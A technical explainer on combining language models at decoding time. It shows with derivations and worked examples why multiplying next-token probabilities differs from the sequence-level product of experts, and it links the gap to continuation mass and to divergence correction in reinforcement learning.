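# Token-level logit products versus sequence-level optimal mixtures in language model decoding

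## Two ways to multiply language models

Decoding-time composition combines several language models while they generate text, without training a new one. For example, a developer with one model tuned to be helpful and another tuned to be harmless may want an assistant somewhere between the two. Training a new model for every possible balance is expensive, so the developer can instead multiply the existing models' probabilities, raising each to a power that reflects that model's importance. The theory behind the technique is based on multiplying the probabilities of complete answers, but in practice the software multiplies the probabilities of the next token (a word or word fragment) at each step. The two procedures generally produce different distributions over answers.

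### How a model produces a response

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given a prompt x, the model generates a response y, the complete sequence of tokens up to and including a special end-of-sequence token. At each step, the prefix h is the prompt followed by the tokens generated so far. Lecture slides from Stanford University describe generation as repeatedly computing the probability of each possible next token from the prior context and then sampling from that distribution.

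The network does not output those probabilities directly. For every token v in the vocabulary it outputs a real number, the logit ℓ(v | h), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(v | h) = exp ℓ(v | h) / Σ_u exp ℓ(u | h)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator.

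The chain rule of probability connects single tokens to whole responses. For a response with tokens y₁, …, y_T,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

So a loop that only ever chooses one token still defines a probability for every complete response. (A model is "tight", in the terminology of *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), if the probabilities of its finite strings sum to one. Some next-token rules fail this, because probability escapes to sequences that never end. A cap on response length removes the problem, and the formulas below assume one.)

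We can also derive next-token probabilities from a distribution over complete responses. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of token v after prefix h as the total probability of all responses that begin with h followed by v, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with h. The correct next-token probability therefore depends on the probabilities of all possible completions of h.

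### What alignment training aims at

Alignment training starts from a reference model π_ref and a reward r(x, y), a number that scores a complete response to a prompt. The reinforcement-learning step, in the summary of Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a policy π, the field's word for a model seen as a distribution over responses, the objective is

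J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over the same responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

If π may be any distribution at all over responses, and not just one that a particular network can represent, this objective has a closed-form optimum:

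π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_r(x)

Here Z_r(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimum is the reference model with its probabilities tilted exponentially toward high reward. To check the formula, solve it for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r, and substitute that into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z_r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

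The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π_r. The identity also implies that a policy whose KL divergence from the optimum is d nats (a nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms) falls exactly βd short of the maximum objective.

Now take several rewards r₁, …, r_m and a specialist model πᵢ for each, and suppose that every specialist is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same reference model and the same β. A user chooses mixing weights wᵢ that are non-negative and sum to one, and wants the optimum for the combined reward r_w = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ. Multiplying the specialists delivers it:

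∏ᵢ πᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ = ∏ᵢ ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β) / Zᵢ(x) )^wᵢ

= π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_w(x, y)/β) / ∏ᵢ Zᵢ(x)^wᵢ

∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_w(x, y)/β)

The last line is the closed-form optimum for r_w, up to a factor that is the same for every response to the prompt. Dividing by the right constant therefore gives the policy the user wants, with no further training. That policy is the sequence-level mixture:

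p(y | x) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y′ ∏ᵢ πᵢ(y′ | x)^wᵢ

The sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response, and the division happens once.

The result changes if the derivation's assumptions fail. If the weights do not sum to one, a factor of π_ref^(1 − Σᵢwᵢ) stays in the formula, and the decoder has to run the reference model as well. If the specialists were trained with different penalties βᵢ, the product still tilts the reference model, but toward Σᵢ (wᵢ/βᵢ)rᵢ, which is not the balance the user asked for.

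In real training, the assumption that each model is exactly optimal for its reward fails. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) address this in *PoEM*, a method for predicting what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, by deriving the reward from the trained model. Up to a constant for each prompt, β log(πᵢ/π_ref) is a reward for which πᵢ is exactly optimal, however badly training went. The sequence-level mixture is then always optimal for the weighted sum of these implicit rewards. They may not match the rewards the developer wrote down, and the choice of decoder has no bearing on whether they do.

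The mixture can also be justified without reference to rewards. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) point out in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that, among all distributions μ over responses, the mixture minimizes the weighted sum of divergences Σᵢ wᵢ KL(μ ‖ πᵢ). By that measure, it is the best compromise between the specialists, however they were trained. Statisticians call this construction the logarithmic opinion pool, and machine-learning researchers call it a product of experts.

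### Multiplying one token at a time

The token-level product applies the same recipe to next-token probabilities. At each prefix h the decoder computes

q(v | h) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(v | h)^wᵢ / z(h), with z(h) = Σ_v ∏ᵢ πᵢ(v | h)^wᵢ

The decoder then draws a token from q, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. The local normalizer z(h) is a sum with one term for each token in the vocabulary, and the decoder recomputes it at every step.

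In code this is a weighted average of logits. The log-probability of a token under specialist i is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the logarithm of ∏ᵢ πᵢ(v | h)^wᵢ is Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(v | h) minus a constant that is again the same for all tokens. Softmax ignores such constants. Hence

q(· | h) = softmax( Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(· | h) )

Suppose that two specialists with equal weights choose between two tokens. One specialist assigns them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the other 0.5 and 0.5. The geometric means are √0.45 ≈ 0.671 and √0.05 ≈ 0.224. They add up to z(h) ≈ 0.894, and dividing by that number gives 0.75 and 0.25. The logit route arrives at the same place. The first specialist's two logits differ by ln 9 and the second's by zero, so the averages differ by ln 3, which softmax converts to 0.75 and 0.25. (A plain average of the probabilities would have given 0.7 and 0.3.)

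The averaged logits are enough for sampling but not for computing z(h). Kurennoy and colleagues note that the normalizer of the averaged logits is a different number from z(h). Log z(h) equals the logarithm of that normalizer minus the weighted sum of the specialists' own log-normalizers.

People use the token-level product because the sum in Z(x) has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, whereas the token-level product needs only 100 sums of 50,000 terms for a response of that length. The mixture's numerator is easy to evaluate for a given response, since each specialist only has to score that response. Sampling is hard because the mixture's next-token probability at a prefix depends on all the ways of finishing the response, and their number grows exponentially with the number of tokens that remain. Chan and colleagues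 observe that most methods for combining language models avoid the string-level computation and merge next-token distributions instead.

The shortcut has modest drawbacks. Every specialist has to process every token, so two models take about twice the time and memory of one. The specialists also need to share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise "the next token" would mean something different for each one.

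### The two papers that made the rule familiar

Averaging logits is older than alignment training, but two papers from 2024 connected it to the KL-regularized objective. Both start with an exact statement about whole responses and end with a rule for single tokens, but they move from responses to tokens at different steps.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, wanted a cheap way to choose β. If β is too large, the aligned model barely moves from the reference model. If it is too small, the model exploits flaws in the reward and its text deteriorates. Finding a good value normally means training and comparing several models. Their method, DeRa, uses just two: the reference model and one model π_β aligned at strength β. Substituting the implicit reward into the closed-form optimum shows that the optimum at strength β/λ is proportional to

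π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y | x)^λ

This is a sequence-level mixture of two models with weights 1 − λ and λ. Changing λ adjusts the penalty without retraining: λ = 2 halves it and λ = 1/2 doubles it. The result is exact if the models being mixed are exact optima, and an appendix extends it to several rewards.

Liu and colleagues then note that the normalizer over all sequences is intractable, so they apply the same formula to one token at a time and normalize at each prefix. They call this a "per-token approximation". Their next proposition proves that the per-token rule equals the softmax of λ times the aligned logits plus (1 − λ) times the reference logits. This identity rewrites the approximation but does not bound its distance from the sequence-level mixture. The approximation is exact at λ = 0, where it returns the reference model, and at λ = 1, where it returns the aligned model.

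For everything else, the paper relies on experiments that compare DeRa with models retrained at strength β/λ. Liu and colleagues expect a significant correlation in task performance rather than a perfect match. That is enough for them to find promising values of β and then retrain at those values. Retrained models only approximate the optimum, so these comparisons mix decoding error with training error.

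Multi-objective decoding (MOD) is the version for several specialists. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers a family of divergence penalties, of which KL is the standard case, and derives the exact optimum for a weighted sum of rewards. Under the KL penalty, this optimum is the sequence-level mixture. The optimum is impractical to sample from, according to the paper, because computing its normalizer requires a loop over all possible responses.

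They avoid this difficulty by looking for a single response instead of a distribution. They want the response with the highest probability under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward is at least some threshold C. Their key theorem states that, for some value of C, the response with the largest weighted product ∏ᵢ πᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ solves this problem. With the KL penalty, the proof is short because the product is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_w(x, y)/β). Let y′ be the response that maximizes the product, and set C to the weighted reward of y′. If another response had at least that much reward and a higher probability under the reference model, its product would be larger, which contradicts the choice of y′.

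The theorem omits the normalizer because dividing every response's score by the same number cannot change which response ranks first. The theorem therefore describes only the most probable response under the sequence-level mixture, not how probability is spread over the others. The threshold C is determined by the solution rather than set by the user.

Finding that peak would still require searching all responses, so Shi and colleagues use greedy search, which takes the best-scoring token at each step. They write that this comes "without much performance loss", but none of the paper's theorems covers this change. Greedy search picks the token with the largest ∏ᵢ πᵢ(v | h)^wᵢ, which is also the most probable token under the token-level product, because dividing by z(h) does not reorder the tokens at a given prefix. An appendix gives the full pipeline as a beam search, which keeps several partial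 responses and ranks them by their weighted products without dividing by the local normalizers. The beam search is approximate because its pruning may discard the opening of the best complete response.

The paper bounds the error that imperfect specialists introduce. Suppose that each specialist's log-probability for every response is within L of the exact optimum's, and that the KL divergence from the reference model to either of them is at most C (unrelated to the threshold). Then the mixture of the trained specialists is within a KL divergence of 2·exp(C)·L of the true optimum. This mixture is over complete responses, so the bound does not extend to token-by-token decoding. L also measures error on whole responses, so small errors on single tokens can add up to a large L when responses are long.

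Shi and colleagues note that MOD "does not yield a sampling policy", so they could not directly measure its KL divergence from the reference model. In their conclusion, they list as a limitation that decoding a response-level distribution token by token may degrade performance.

Both rules, or close variants, are in current use. *PoEM* applies the weighted product at every prefix, and Hamidieh and colleagues say the result is not generally identical to the globally normalized distribution they derived. *LLMdoctor* (2026) includes MOD among its baselines, with separately trained helpfulness and harmlessness models. *MATO* (2026) uses one base model under several prompts as its specialists, with each prompt describing a different preference. It multiplies their weighted next-token distributions, includes another factor from a prompt that combines all the preferences, and then adjusts the result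 before sampling each token.

Sampling from averaged logits, rather than taking the top token, defines a distribution over complete responses. By the chain rule, the weighted next-token probabilities along a response multiply to exactly the numerator of the sequence-level mixture. The mixture divides this numerator by one number for the whole prompt, while the token-level product divides it by the product of the normalizers z(h) at every prefix h of the response.

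## Why per-token normalization changes the distribution

One symbol shortens the algebra. For any string of tokens c that can follow a prefix h, let

G(c | h) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(c | h)^wᵢ

be the specialists' weighted product. Probabilities multiply along a string, and so do their weighted products. If hv stands for the prefix h with the token v appended, then G(vc | h) = G(v | h) · G(c | hv). The sequence-level mixture is now p(y | x) = G(y | x)/Z(x), and the token-level product is q(v | h) = G(v | h)/z(h).

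### The factor between the two distributions

Take a response y with tokens y₁, …, y_T, and let hₜ be the prefix just before token yₜ. The token-level product gives this response the probability

q(y | x) = ∏ₜ G(yₜ | hₜ)/z(hₜ) = G(y | x)/ρ(y | x), with ρ(y | x) = ∏ₜ z(hₜ)

The number ρ is the accumulated normalizer. Since G(y | x) equals Z(x) · p(y | x), rearranging gives

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · ρ(y | x)/Z(x)

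Kurennoy and colleagues call this the local-normalizer identity. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 on the left, so Z(x) = E_q[ρ], the average accumulated normalizer over responses sampled from the token-level product. The ratio p/q for a response is therefore its ρ divided by the average ρ. The token-level product produces responses with below-average ρ too often and those with above-average ρ too rarely. The two distributions match only when ρ is the same for every response. Hamidieh and colleagues likewise say that the two are similar in special cases where the normalizers do not depend on the generated trajectory.

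The identity also gives the size of the gap. Take the logarithm of q/p = Z/ρ and average it over q:

KL(q ‖ p) = log E_q[ρ] − E_q[log ρ]

This is the logarithm of an average minus the average of a logarithm, which is zero when ρ is constant and positive otherwise. It depends only on the relative spread of ρ. If ρ were 0.001 for every response, the token-level product would be exact, even though the specialists would disagree badly on every response.

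The decoder can record the local normalizers as it generates and use them to compute ρ for each sampled response. Correction methods use ρ as an importance weight.

### The exact rule for the next token

The identity compares complete responses. To find out at which token the two distributions part, we need the mixture's own next-token probabilities.

Define the continuation mass of a prefix as the sum of the weighted product over every way c of finishing the response:

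M(h) = Σ_c G(c | h)

For a finished response there is nothing left to add, and M = 1. At the prompt, M(x) is the normalizer Z(x). Write G(h | x) for the weighted product of the tokens generated so far. The responses that begin with h then have total probability G(h | x) · M(h)/Z(x), and those that begin with hv have G(h | x) · G(v | h) · M(hv)/Z(x). The mixture's next-token probability is the second total divided by the first:

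p(v | h) = G(v | h) · M(hv)/M(h)

The denominator M(h) is the same for every candidate token and only makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor M(hv), the continuation mass after token v, differs between candidates. The sequence-level mixture and the token-level product both compute G(v | h), but the product leaves out M(hv) and normalizes as if every candidate had the same continuation mass.

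Both z(h) and M(h) are sums of weighted products that start at h, but they run over different things. The local normalizer runs over single next tokens, and the continuation mass runs over complete continuations. Splitting off the first token connects the two:

M(h) = Σ_v G(v | h) · M(hv) = z(h) · Σ_v q(v | h) · M(hv)

Applying this again at each later prefix shows that M(h) is the expected product of the local normalizers from h to the end of the response, with completions sampled from the token-level product. A decoder could compute M exactly by working backwards from all finished responses, but in practice it generates forwards and cannot evaluate every possible continuation.

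This also explains why the division does harm. At prefix h, the decoder divides all candidates by the same z(h), which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Later normalizers, beginning with z(hv), should influence the choice of the next token v, but the decoder computes z(hv) only after choosing v, and then divides by it. If the weighted products after v add up to 0.6, the division scales them back up to 1. Under the mixture, the missing 0.4 would have lowered v's weight.

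The same omission occurs with a single model when a decoder raises the model's probabilities to a power α. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses such powers to sample from small models and derives the exact next-token rule for this case. Its tractable sampler leaves out a continuation factor of the same form, so it matches the exact rule only when that factor is the same for every possible next token.

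A similar omission can occur when combining diffusion image generators, which start from noise and gradually remove it, estimating at each step the clean image behind the current noisy one, xₜ. Hamidieh and colleagues derive the estimate for a weighted product of several such models. It equals the weighted average of the models' estimates plus σ²(t) ∇ log Z(xₜ), where σ(t) is the noise level and Z(xₜ) is the normalizer of the product over clean images given xₜ. Z(xₜ) is a continuation mass because it sums over all the images that xₜ could turn into. Averaging the estimates drops the gradient term, just as averaging logits drops M(hv).

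### Four responses worked by hand

In an example from Kurennoy and colleagues, two equally weighted specialists produce two-token responses. For the first token, both assign probability 3/8 to 0 and 5/8 to 1. After 0, both assign 1/2 to each of the second tokens, − and +. After 1, the first specialist assigns 0.9 to + and the second assigns 0.9 to −.

After a first token of 0, the two specialists make identical predictions, so the continuation mass is 1. After a first token of 1, each of the two continuations has the weighted product √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the continuation mass is 0.6. The exact rule multiplies each first token's weight by its continuation mass, which gives 3/8 × 1 = 3/8 for token 0 and 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8 for token 1. The mixture therefore gives each first token probability 1/2. The token-level product omits the continuation mass, so the probabilities stay at 3/8 and 5/8.

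| Response | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Weighted product | ρ | Token-level product | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 − | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| 0 + | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 − | 1/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 0.6 | 5/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 + | 9/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 0.6 | 5/16 | 1/4 |

The weighted products sum to Z(x) = 3/4, which is also the average of ρ under the token-level product, 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 0.6. For the last row, the identity gives 5/16 × 0.6 ÷ 3/4 = 1/4, the correct value.

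Within each branch, both distributions split the probability evenly between − and +, so the divergence comes entirely from the first token:

KL(q ‖ p) = (3/8) ln(3/4) + (5/8) ln(5/4) ≈ −0.108 + 0.139 ≈ 0.032 nats

The formula in terms of ρ gives the same value, ln 0.75 − (5/8) ln 0.6 ≈ 0.032. The token-level product puts 12.5 percentage points too much probability on responses that begin with 1.

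The error occurs at the first token, where the specialists agree perfectly. At the prompt, z(x) = 3/8 + 5/8 = 1, and the next-token distributions show no sign of a problem. After a first token of 1, the specialists contradict each other, but the token-level product still chooses the second token with exactly the right probabilities because no further tokens follow it. A low local normalizer is thus a sign that earlier choices may have been wrong, but it does not show that the choice at that prefix is wrong.

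### Disagreement now and disagreement later

The local normalizers and continuation masses in the example are all at most 1. This holds whenever the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Hölder's inequality states that, for such weights,

Σ_c ∏ᵢ πᵢ(c | h)^wᵢ ≤ ∏ᵢ ( Σ_c πᵢ(c | h) )^wᵢ

Each sum on the right adds up one specialist's probabilities and equals 1, so M(h) ≤ 1. The weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means is enough to prove this. For each continuation c, the weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities is at most their weighted arithmetic mean Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ(c | h). The arithmetic means sum to 1 over all continuations, so the geometric means sum to at most 1. Equality holds only if all specialists with positive weight assign the same distribution over continuations.

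The same argument over single tokens gives z(h) ≤ 1. M(h) equals z(h) times an average of later continuation masses, so it never exceeds z(h). The specialists can agree on the next token and disagree afterwards, as in the example, but disagreement on the next token always lowers M(h).

The amount by which these numbers fall short of 1 has a precise meaning. By the definition of the token-level product, log q(v | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ log πᵢ(v | h) − log z(h). Averaging over tokens sampled from q and rearranging gives

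−log z(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL( q(· | h) ‖ πᵢ(· | h) )

So −log z(h) is the weighted average divergence of the compromise from the specialists at the next token. Heskes derived the same quantity for ensembles of neural networks in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* (1997) and called it the ambiguity. In prediction, a pool gains most from members that disagree, because its divergence from the true distribution equals the average divergence of its members minus the ambiguity. The present problem does not arise in that setting, because each network made one prediction and the pool normalized once.

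Sequential generation normalizes at every token, and −log ρ is the total disagreement along a response. The token-level product does not reduce a response's probability to account for this total. By the identity for p, the mixture multiplies the token-level product's probability for each response by exp(−total disagreement), up to a constant.

Continuation mass has an analogous reading, with whole continuations in place of single tokens:

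−log M(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL( p(· | h) ‖ πᵢ(· | h) )

Here both distributions range over complete ways of finishing the response. For two specialists with weights w and 1 − w, strictly between 0 and 1, we can also express the disagreement without the mixture in the middle. The Rényi divergence of order w between two distributions P and Q is D_w(P ‖ Q) = log( Σ_c P(c)^w Q(c)^(1−w) )/(w − 1). It belongs to a family that approaches the KL divergence as the order approaches 1. Substituting the specialists' continuations for P and Q gives

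−log M(h) = (1 − w) · D_w( π₁(· | h) ‖ π₂(· | h) )

The exact next-token rule then becomes

p(v | h) ∝ G(v | h) · exp( −(1 − w) · D_w( π₁(· | hv) ‖ π₂(· | hv) ) )

The first factor measures the specialists' joint support for the token. The second reduces the token's weight when the specialists' continuations after it diverge. The token-level product lacks this second factor, so it can't shift probability away from tokens that lead to conflict, as the mixture does. In the example, with equal weights and a first token of 1, the second factor is exactly 0.6.

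The direction of the discount depends on the sign of the weights. When DeRa halves the KL penalty, it gives the aligned model a weight of 2 and the reference model a weight of −1. These weights sum to one, but the negative weight reverses Hölder's inequality. The continuation mass becomes the sum of π_β(c | h)²/π_ref(c | h), which is at least 1 and grows with the divergence between the two models. The sequence-level mixture therefore raises the probability of tokens after which the aligned model departs strongly from the reference model. Per-token normalization drops the continuation mass, so it gives those tokens too little probability.

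Chan and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows the omitted factor in ordinary text. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and used a beam search guided by the token-level product to look for completions that suit both. They then scored each of the 200 completions it produced by its token-level probability and by the product of the entire completion's probabilities under the two prompts.

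The token-level scores gave relatively more weight to completions such as "a great guy." and relatively less to "Carl Sagan." Chan and colleagues suggest that words like "a" and "my" are probable openings after either prompt, so the token-level rule gives them high scores regardless of what follows. In terms of continuation mass, the two prompts presumably diverge after "a", since each leads to its own kind of description, but both make "Sagan" likely after "Carl".

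To check what a user would want, Chan and colleagues also scored the completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". Whole-completion scores correlated with scores under this third prompt at 0.958, while token-level scores correlated at 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The low token-level correlation probably exaggerates the contrast, because the search had already kept only completions with high token-level scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. GPT-2 is also an old and small model, and two prompts about people's favorites make generic openings easy to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect usually is.

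### Soft values do not add up

Disagreement explains the missing factor without any mention of rewards. If the specialists come from KL-regularized training, the same factor has a second description, in terms of value functions. A value function assigns to each unfinished response a number for how well it can turn out. For a reward r and penalty strength β, the soft value of a prefix is

V(h) = β log E[ exp(r(x, hc)/β) ]

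where the average runs over completions c that the reference model generates from h. For a finished response, the soft value is the reward itself. The exponential gives high-reward completions extra weight, so V(h) lies above the reference model's average reward whenever the rewards vary.

Soft values determine the optimal policy one token at a time. Add up the closed-form optimum π_r over all responses that begin with h. The result is

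π_r(h | x) = π_ref(h | x) · exp( (V(h) − V(x))/β )

The ratio of the aligned model's probability for a prefix to the reference model's thus determines the prefix's soft value, up to the constant V(x). *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) omits the constant and scores partial responses by the log-ratio of a small aligned model to its reference model. It uses these scores to guide a search over a larger model's output.

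Applying the formula to hv and to h, and dividing, gives the rule for a single token:

π_r(v | h) = π_ref(v | h) · exp( (V(hv) − V(h))/β )

The difference A(h, v) = V(hv) − V(h) is the soft advantage of the token, the change in soft value that results from choosing it. Let Vᵢ be the soft value for reward rᵢ and V_w the soft value for the combined reward r_w. Multiplying the specialists' next-token probabilities then produces

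token-level product: q(v | h) ∝ π_ref(v | h) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(hv)/β )

sequence-level mixture: p(v | h) ∝ π_ref(v | h) · exp( V_w(hv)/β )

The token-level product averages the soft values for the separate rewards. The optimal policy needs the soft value for the averaged reward. To compare them, apply the last formula for π_r to all the tokens of a completion c. Specialist i assigns it the probability π_ref(c | h) · exp((rᵢ(x, hc) − Vᵢ(h))/β). Take the weighted product over specialists and sum over c. The values Vᵢ(h) do not depend on c and come out of the sum, which leaves M(h) = exp( (V_w(h) − Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(h))/β ), or

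β log M(h) = V_w(h) − Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(h)

By Hölder's inequality, M(h) is at most 1, so the left side is never positive. The soft value of the combination is therefore at most the weighted average of the individual soft values. For imperfectly trained specialists, the result holds with their implicit rewards.

Under one fixed policy, the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards equals the weighted sum of their expected values. Soft values don't add this way because each Vᵢ is what a policy can attain by pursuing reward i alone. The average Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(h) therefore evaluates each reward on the completions that suit it best, even though a real response has only one completion for all the rewards.

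The four-response example makes this concrete. Its specialists are the exact optima, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response probability 1/4, for the following rewards. Both objectives assign ln 3 to each response that begins with 0. For responses that begin with 1, each objective assigns ln 9 to its preferred ending and 0 to the other. (Exponentiated, the rewards are 3, 3, 9 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 16, recovers the probabilities in the table.)

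After a first token of 1, the soft value under either objective is ln((9 + 1)/2) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. After 0, it is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so starting with 1 is better under each objective alone. But the combined reward of a response that begins with 1 is (ln 9 + 0)/2 = ln 3 with either ending, so all four responses have the same combined reward and the optimal policy is the reference model. The token-level product still moves away from the reference model, incurring a KL penalty of 0.032 with no gain in reward. After a first token of 1, the combined soft value minus the average of the individual soft values is ln 3 − ln 5 = ln 0.6, the logarithm of the continuation mass.

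Advantages do not add up either. Subtracting the value identity at h from the one at hv gives

A_w(h, v) = Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ(h, v) + β log M(hv) − β log M(h)

The error in values always has the same sign, but the error in advantages can be positive or negative because M(hv) may be larger or smaller than M(h). In the example, starting with 1 has an advantage of ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22 under both objectives, and starting with 0 has an advantage of ln(3/4) ≈ −0.29. The true combined advantages are both zero, so the average overstates the advantage of starting with 1 and understates that of starting with 0.

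### Divergence correction

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem before language-model alignment researchers did. In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues proposed combining skills that a robot had learned separately by averaging their action values. An action value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In this setting, optimal policies choose actions in proportion to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where the temperature α sets how strongly the objective rewards randomness. Averaging action values therefore multiplies the policies state by state, which is the same operation as averaging logits.

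Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call this rule compositional optimism, because it acts as though the returns of both skills were achievable at once. They prove how to repair it. For a combined reward b·rᵢ + (1 − b)·rⱼ, the optimal action value is

Q_b(s, a) = b·Qⁱ(s, a) + (1 − b)·Qʲ(s, a) − C(s, a)

The divergence correction C satisfies the recursion

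C(s, a) = −αγ E_s′[ log ∫ πᵢ(a′ | s′)^b πⱼ(a′ | s′)^(1−b) exp(−C(s′, a′)/α) da′ ]

Here s′ is the state that follows, a′ the action taken there, and γ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The proof uses soft Q-iteration, a procedure that converges to the optimal action values from any reasonable starting point, and starts it from the plain weighted sum. Each update adds the immediate reward to the discounted soft value of the next state. By optimality, Hunt and colleagues can replace each Qⁱ(s′, a′) with Vⁱ(s′) + α log πᵢ(a′ | s′). The state values do not depend on a′, so they can be moved outside the logarithm, where they combine with the immediate rewards to give the weighted sum of Qⁱ and Qʲ again. The terms left inside the logarithm give the next step of the recursion for C. By induction, the weighted sum minus the current C is the correct iterate at every stage,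 and the limit is optimal.

In text generation, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. The next state is simply the prefix with that token appended, so the expectation over s′ disappears. There is no discounting, the vocabulary turns the integral into a sum, and β takes the place of α. (Hunt and colleagues reward randomness instead of penalizing distance from a reference model. As Kurennoy and colleagues note, we can absorb the shared reference model into each reward.) The recursion becomes

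C(h, v) = −β log Σ_u G(u | hv) · exp( −C(hv, u)/β )

If we set exp(−C(h, v)/β) = M(hv), this becomes M(hv) = Σ_u G(u | hv) · M(hvu), which continuation masses satisfy. The divergence correction for a token is therefore C(h, v) = −β log M(hv).

Starting from C = 0, each pass of the iteration extends the correction by one position, moving it from z toward M. The first pass gives −β log z(hv), the disagreement at the position right after v. The second pass includes the position after that, and so on until the end of the longest response. One pass is enough in the four-response example, but with long responses, a correction that stops after a few passes misses any conflict at later positions.

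Hunt and colleagues built tasks where this matters, which they call "tricky". In an 8-by-8 grid world, each of two tasks offers a reward of 1 near one corner, at places that do not overlap, and both offer 0.75 at the same place in the opposite corner. The optimal policy for each task alone heads for that task's reward of 1. When the tasks are weighted equally, each reward of 1 is worth only 0.5 and the shared reward is worth 0.75, so the best combined policy goes to the opposite corner. Averaging the action values sends the agent toward the rewards of 1, because the two policies agree on the route and diverge only on arrival. With the divergence correction, the agent finds the shared reward. The four-response example has the same structure, with early agreement and a conflict at the end.

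Averaging also did poorly, and the learned correction found good policies, in all of the tricky tasks that used simulated bodies with continuous movements: a point mass, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant". Averaging worked well in the grid world when the tasks were compatible, such as moving left and moving up. Hunt and colleagues designed the tricky tasks to expose the failure, so their results show that the omitted term can reverse a decision, but not how often this happens when specialists share a reference model and a KL penalty keeps them close to it.

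The correction is hard to learn because it depends on the mixing weight as well as on the state and action. The method extends to any number of policies by replacing the two-way product with ∏ᵢ πᵢ^wᵢ, but Hunt and colleagues warn that estimation becomes harder as the number grows. For two policies, they also tried learning C only for b = 1/2 and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This scaling is exact for Gaussian policies of equal variance if the correction does not depend on the action. It is close for the second token of the four-response example with b = 1/4, where the true value of −ln M is 0.367 and the scaling gives 0.75 × 0.511 ≈ 0.383. In the experiments, this shortcut did almost as well as the full correction in every task except the point mass.

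*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem from weighted averages to arbitrary functions of the rewards, such as their minimum or maximum. Its version includes a reference policy, so it applies to KL-regularized alignment without the absorption step. The paper also proves that the correction is the optimal value function of another task. For a weighted average of rewards, that task's reference policy is the token-level product, and choosing token v at prefix h earns the reward β log z(hv), which is zero if the specialists agree at the next position and negative if they do not.

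The sequence-level mixture is therefore what ideal KL-regularized training would produce if it started from the token-level product and penalized every disagreement among the specialists. The local-normalizer identity gives the same result, since q · ρ is q tilted by exp(r/β) with r = β log ρ. In small mazes where the agent could earn the larger of two rewards, Adamczyk and colleagues found that iterating on the correction converged much faster than solving the combined task from scratch. Exact computation over every state is possible in those mazes but not in text.

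A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023), uses bounds instead of learning. It shows that any estimate of the action values gives an interval containing the true values, with ends that depend on the estimate's largest and smallest one-step errors. If the estimate is the weighted sum of the specialists' action values, the one-step error is β log z(hv), again without discounting. For responses of limited length, the corresponding bound follows from writing M(h) as an average of products of local normalizers. With n tokens left to generate, M(h) lies between the smallest local normalizer to the power n and the largest to the power n. The interval is wide because a single prefix where the specialists disagree severely sets the lower end, even if the decoder almost never reaches that prefix.

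## When the token-level product is exact and how wrong it can be

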